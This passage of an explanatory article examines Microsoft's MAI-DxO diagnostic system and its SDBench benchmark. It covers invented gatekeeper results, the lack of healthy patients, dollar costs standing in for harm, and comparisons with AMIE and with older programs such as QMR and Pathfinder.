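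| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | about 85% | about 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard cases | 46.4% | almost 69% |

On the hard cases, MAI-DxO also reduced GPT-5's test costs from about $8,400 to $5,400 per case. On the emergency cases, it made little difference to the accuracy or cost of GPT-5 or GPT-5.5, so the large lead over physicians there came almost entirely from the language models rather than the five roles. Microsoft's researchers replied that gains shrink as models approach the highest possible score, and a spokesperson said that the panel addresses the broader problem of getting both accuracy and cost right. The spokesperson's description fits the hard cases better than the emergency cases, where the panel didn't lower costs.

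Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the high scores. Most of the 56 recent cases in the preprint appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did as well on them as on older cases. This evidence is weaker for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. But GPT-5.5 used on its own did worse on the hard cases than the older GPT-5, which would be surprising if it had remembered more of the answers.

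### Invented test results

A published case contains only the tests that the patient's doctors ordered and the journal printed. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" to requests for anything else, but this hinted that the request was on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the rest of the case, without saying that it was invented.

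Invented results can make up much of a consultation. In the Erdheim-Chester disease case, the gatekeeper invented 12 of its 21 answers, including the biopsy report, the leg X-rays and the normal antibody level that changed the ranking. Of the three final results, only the mutation test was real.

Because the gatekeeper is given the diagnosis, it may report textbook results more often than they occur in real patients. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and a sign occurs in 80 per cent of patients with one and 5 per cent of patients with the other. A doctor who diagnosed by that sign alone would be right in 87.5 per cent of real patients. If the gatekeeper always reported the typical finding for the true disease, the same doctor would be right every time.

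Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, both real and invented. The reviewers flagged eight as possible problems but agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. They were looking for answers that revealed too much, not checking whether atypical results occurred as often as they do in practice, which would require comparing many invented results with results from real patients. Physicians and programs both received invented results, so any distortion probably raised both groups' scores and would have most helped those who ordered the most informative tests.

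### No healthy patients

Every patient in the 2025 benchmark had a disease that a journal's editors considered worth publishing a case about. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who was healthy or had a minor complaint.

For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 tired patients have a serious rare disease. A program identifies 9 of them but also wrongly diagnoses a serious disease in 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50 people. It would score 90 per cent on a benchmark that contained only the 10 sick patients. In the clinic, only 9 of its 59 diagnoses of serious disease would be correct.

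The emergency cases in the 2026 version are closer to ordinary practice, but they may not settle this point. Their format resembles a discharge summary, which a hospital writes for a patient it has admitted. The cases therefore probably include few or no people who came to the emergency department and went home with nothing seriously wrong, and much of ACI-TIPI's value was in recognising such people.

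### Money in place of harm

Some of the older programs counted a test's risk or the harm of delay as part of its cost, whereas SDBench counts only its price in dollars. Nori and colleagues argue that price often reflects invasiveness and waiting time, and that the same prices applied to everyone evaluated. They also acknowledge that a practical program would have to consider risk, discomfort and delay separately.

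A test's price can be a poor guide to its risk of harm. A brain MRI is expensive but rarely harms patients, while a needle biopsy near the kidney can cause bleeding. In the transcript, Dr. Stewardship approved the biopsy after checking that it was essential, that it duplicated nothing and that the panel had ordered no more than three tests, but did not mention bleeding.

The benchmark also treats all wrong diagnoses alike, whether the patient has a harmless condition or a fatal one. Pathfinder's evaluation had used utilities to distinguish these cases. Without utilities, it is hard to choose between MAI-DxO's settings. Moving from the cheapest setting in the table to the most accurate adds $4,788 per case and yields 5.6 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That might be well worth paying to diagnose a curable cancer, but far too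 much for a condition that gets better by itself.

### From simulations to clinics

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. Other groups' studies have come closer to real care, but they did not establish this either.

Brodeur and colleagues, who had earlier tested OpenAI's o1-preview on probability estimates, published a study in *Science* in April 2026 that included real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that they graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to hospital. On arrival, when the least information was available, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67 per cent of 76 cases, compared with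 55 per cent for a physician. The patients had already been treated, so the model could not affect their care. The model also worked only from text and without a doctor, so the study could not show whether doctors would have used its advice well.

Google tested its chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) on patients who were still waiting for a diagnosis. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) describes the test as an evaluation in a working primary care clinic. AMIE took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every conversation. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation for any of the preset safety reasons, but that they corrected or added to as many as six.

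The absence of safety stops in 98 conversations is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. At that rate, a clinic seeing 30 patients a day would have nearly one safety stop daily. The study also had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company. It therefore can't show whether AMIE improved diagnosis or saved doctors time, and constant supervision would make routine use expensive. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, adds that human doctors still wrote better treatment plans.

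Like Warner's 1972 program, AMIE took the history directly from the patient, which spared the doctor the typing. AMIE's patients could describe their problems in their own words, whereas Warner's could answer only yes or no.

Microsoft is planning a study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess, though 박 reports that it has already begun. Patients will receive their usual care, and those who consent will also answer questions from MAI-DxO. The researchers will then compare its recommendations with the doctors'. Сизов reports that Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health work, expects the study to be the largest of its kind. The design is safe for patients, but like the first Leeds trial, it can test only the program's accuracy, not whether the program would improve care.

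In October 2026 King described MAI-DxO as ready for evaluation in real conditions, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that generative AI in health care was still at an early stage. Microsoft already sells dictation and radiology software to clinicians and sees MAI-DxO as an extension of this work. Dictation software already receives the doctor's account of the patient, so it might solve a problem with the older programs. ACI-TIPI had caught on only after manufacturers built it into a machine that doctors already used.

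### Old obstacles for the new programs

Language models have removed the calculation problem that made QMR-DT too slow for doctors. In the preprint, running the models for MAI-DxO cost about 15 cents per case. Language models can also understand ordinary notes and a patient's own words, so nobody has to translate findings into a program's vocabulary.

The gatekeeper reports each finding accurately and in clinical language, but in a hospital somebody has to hear the murmur or recognise the cell, and may make mistakes. Pathfinder's users had the same difficulty when reading their slides.

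Doctors must also decide when to believe the program. Users of QMR and ILIAD sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis after consulting the program. The MAI-DxO results are for the program alone. Suppose a doctor is right in 47 per cent of emergency cases and a program is right in 80 per cent. If the doctor tossed a coin to choose between their answers, the chosen answer would be right in about 64 per cent of cases. Judging well when to accept the program's answer would raise that figure, and habitually rejecting unexpected answers would lower it.

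Maintaining MAI-DxO does not require revising disease profiles, as maintaining QMR did. Nori and colleagues say that hospitals do not have to keep up with each new version if a system works with any model. But a new model can be worse at this task, as GPT-5.5 was on the hard cases without the panel. A hospital that changed models would have to retest the whole system, because it would have no list of altered entries to check.

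Trust and regulation also remain obstacles. King told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft was committed to "rigorous safety testing, clinical validation, and regulatory reviews". The same article cites a survey in which 63 per cent of clinicians and 48 per cent of American patients were optimistic that AI could improve health outcomes. But optimism is a weak predictor of use. Doctors who had tried the Leeds program overwhelmingly favoured it, yet it did not come into regular large-scale use.

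That program also lost accuracy when other hospitals used it. Beth Israel Deaconess supplied the emergency records for SDBench and the patients for Brodeur's study, took part in the AMIE study, and is the partner for Microsoft's next study. Good results there would not show how well these programs work with other hospitals' patients, records and habits.
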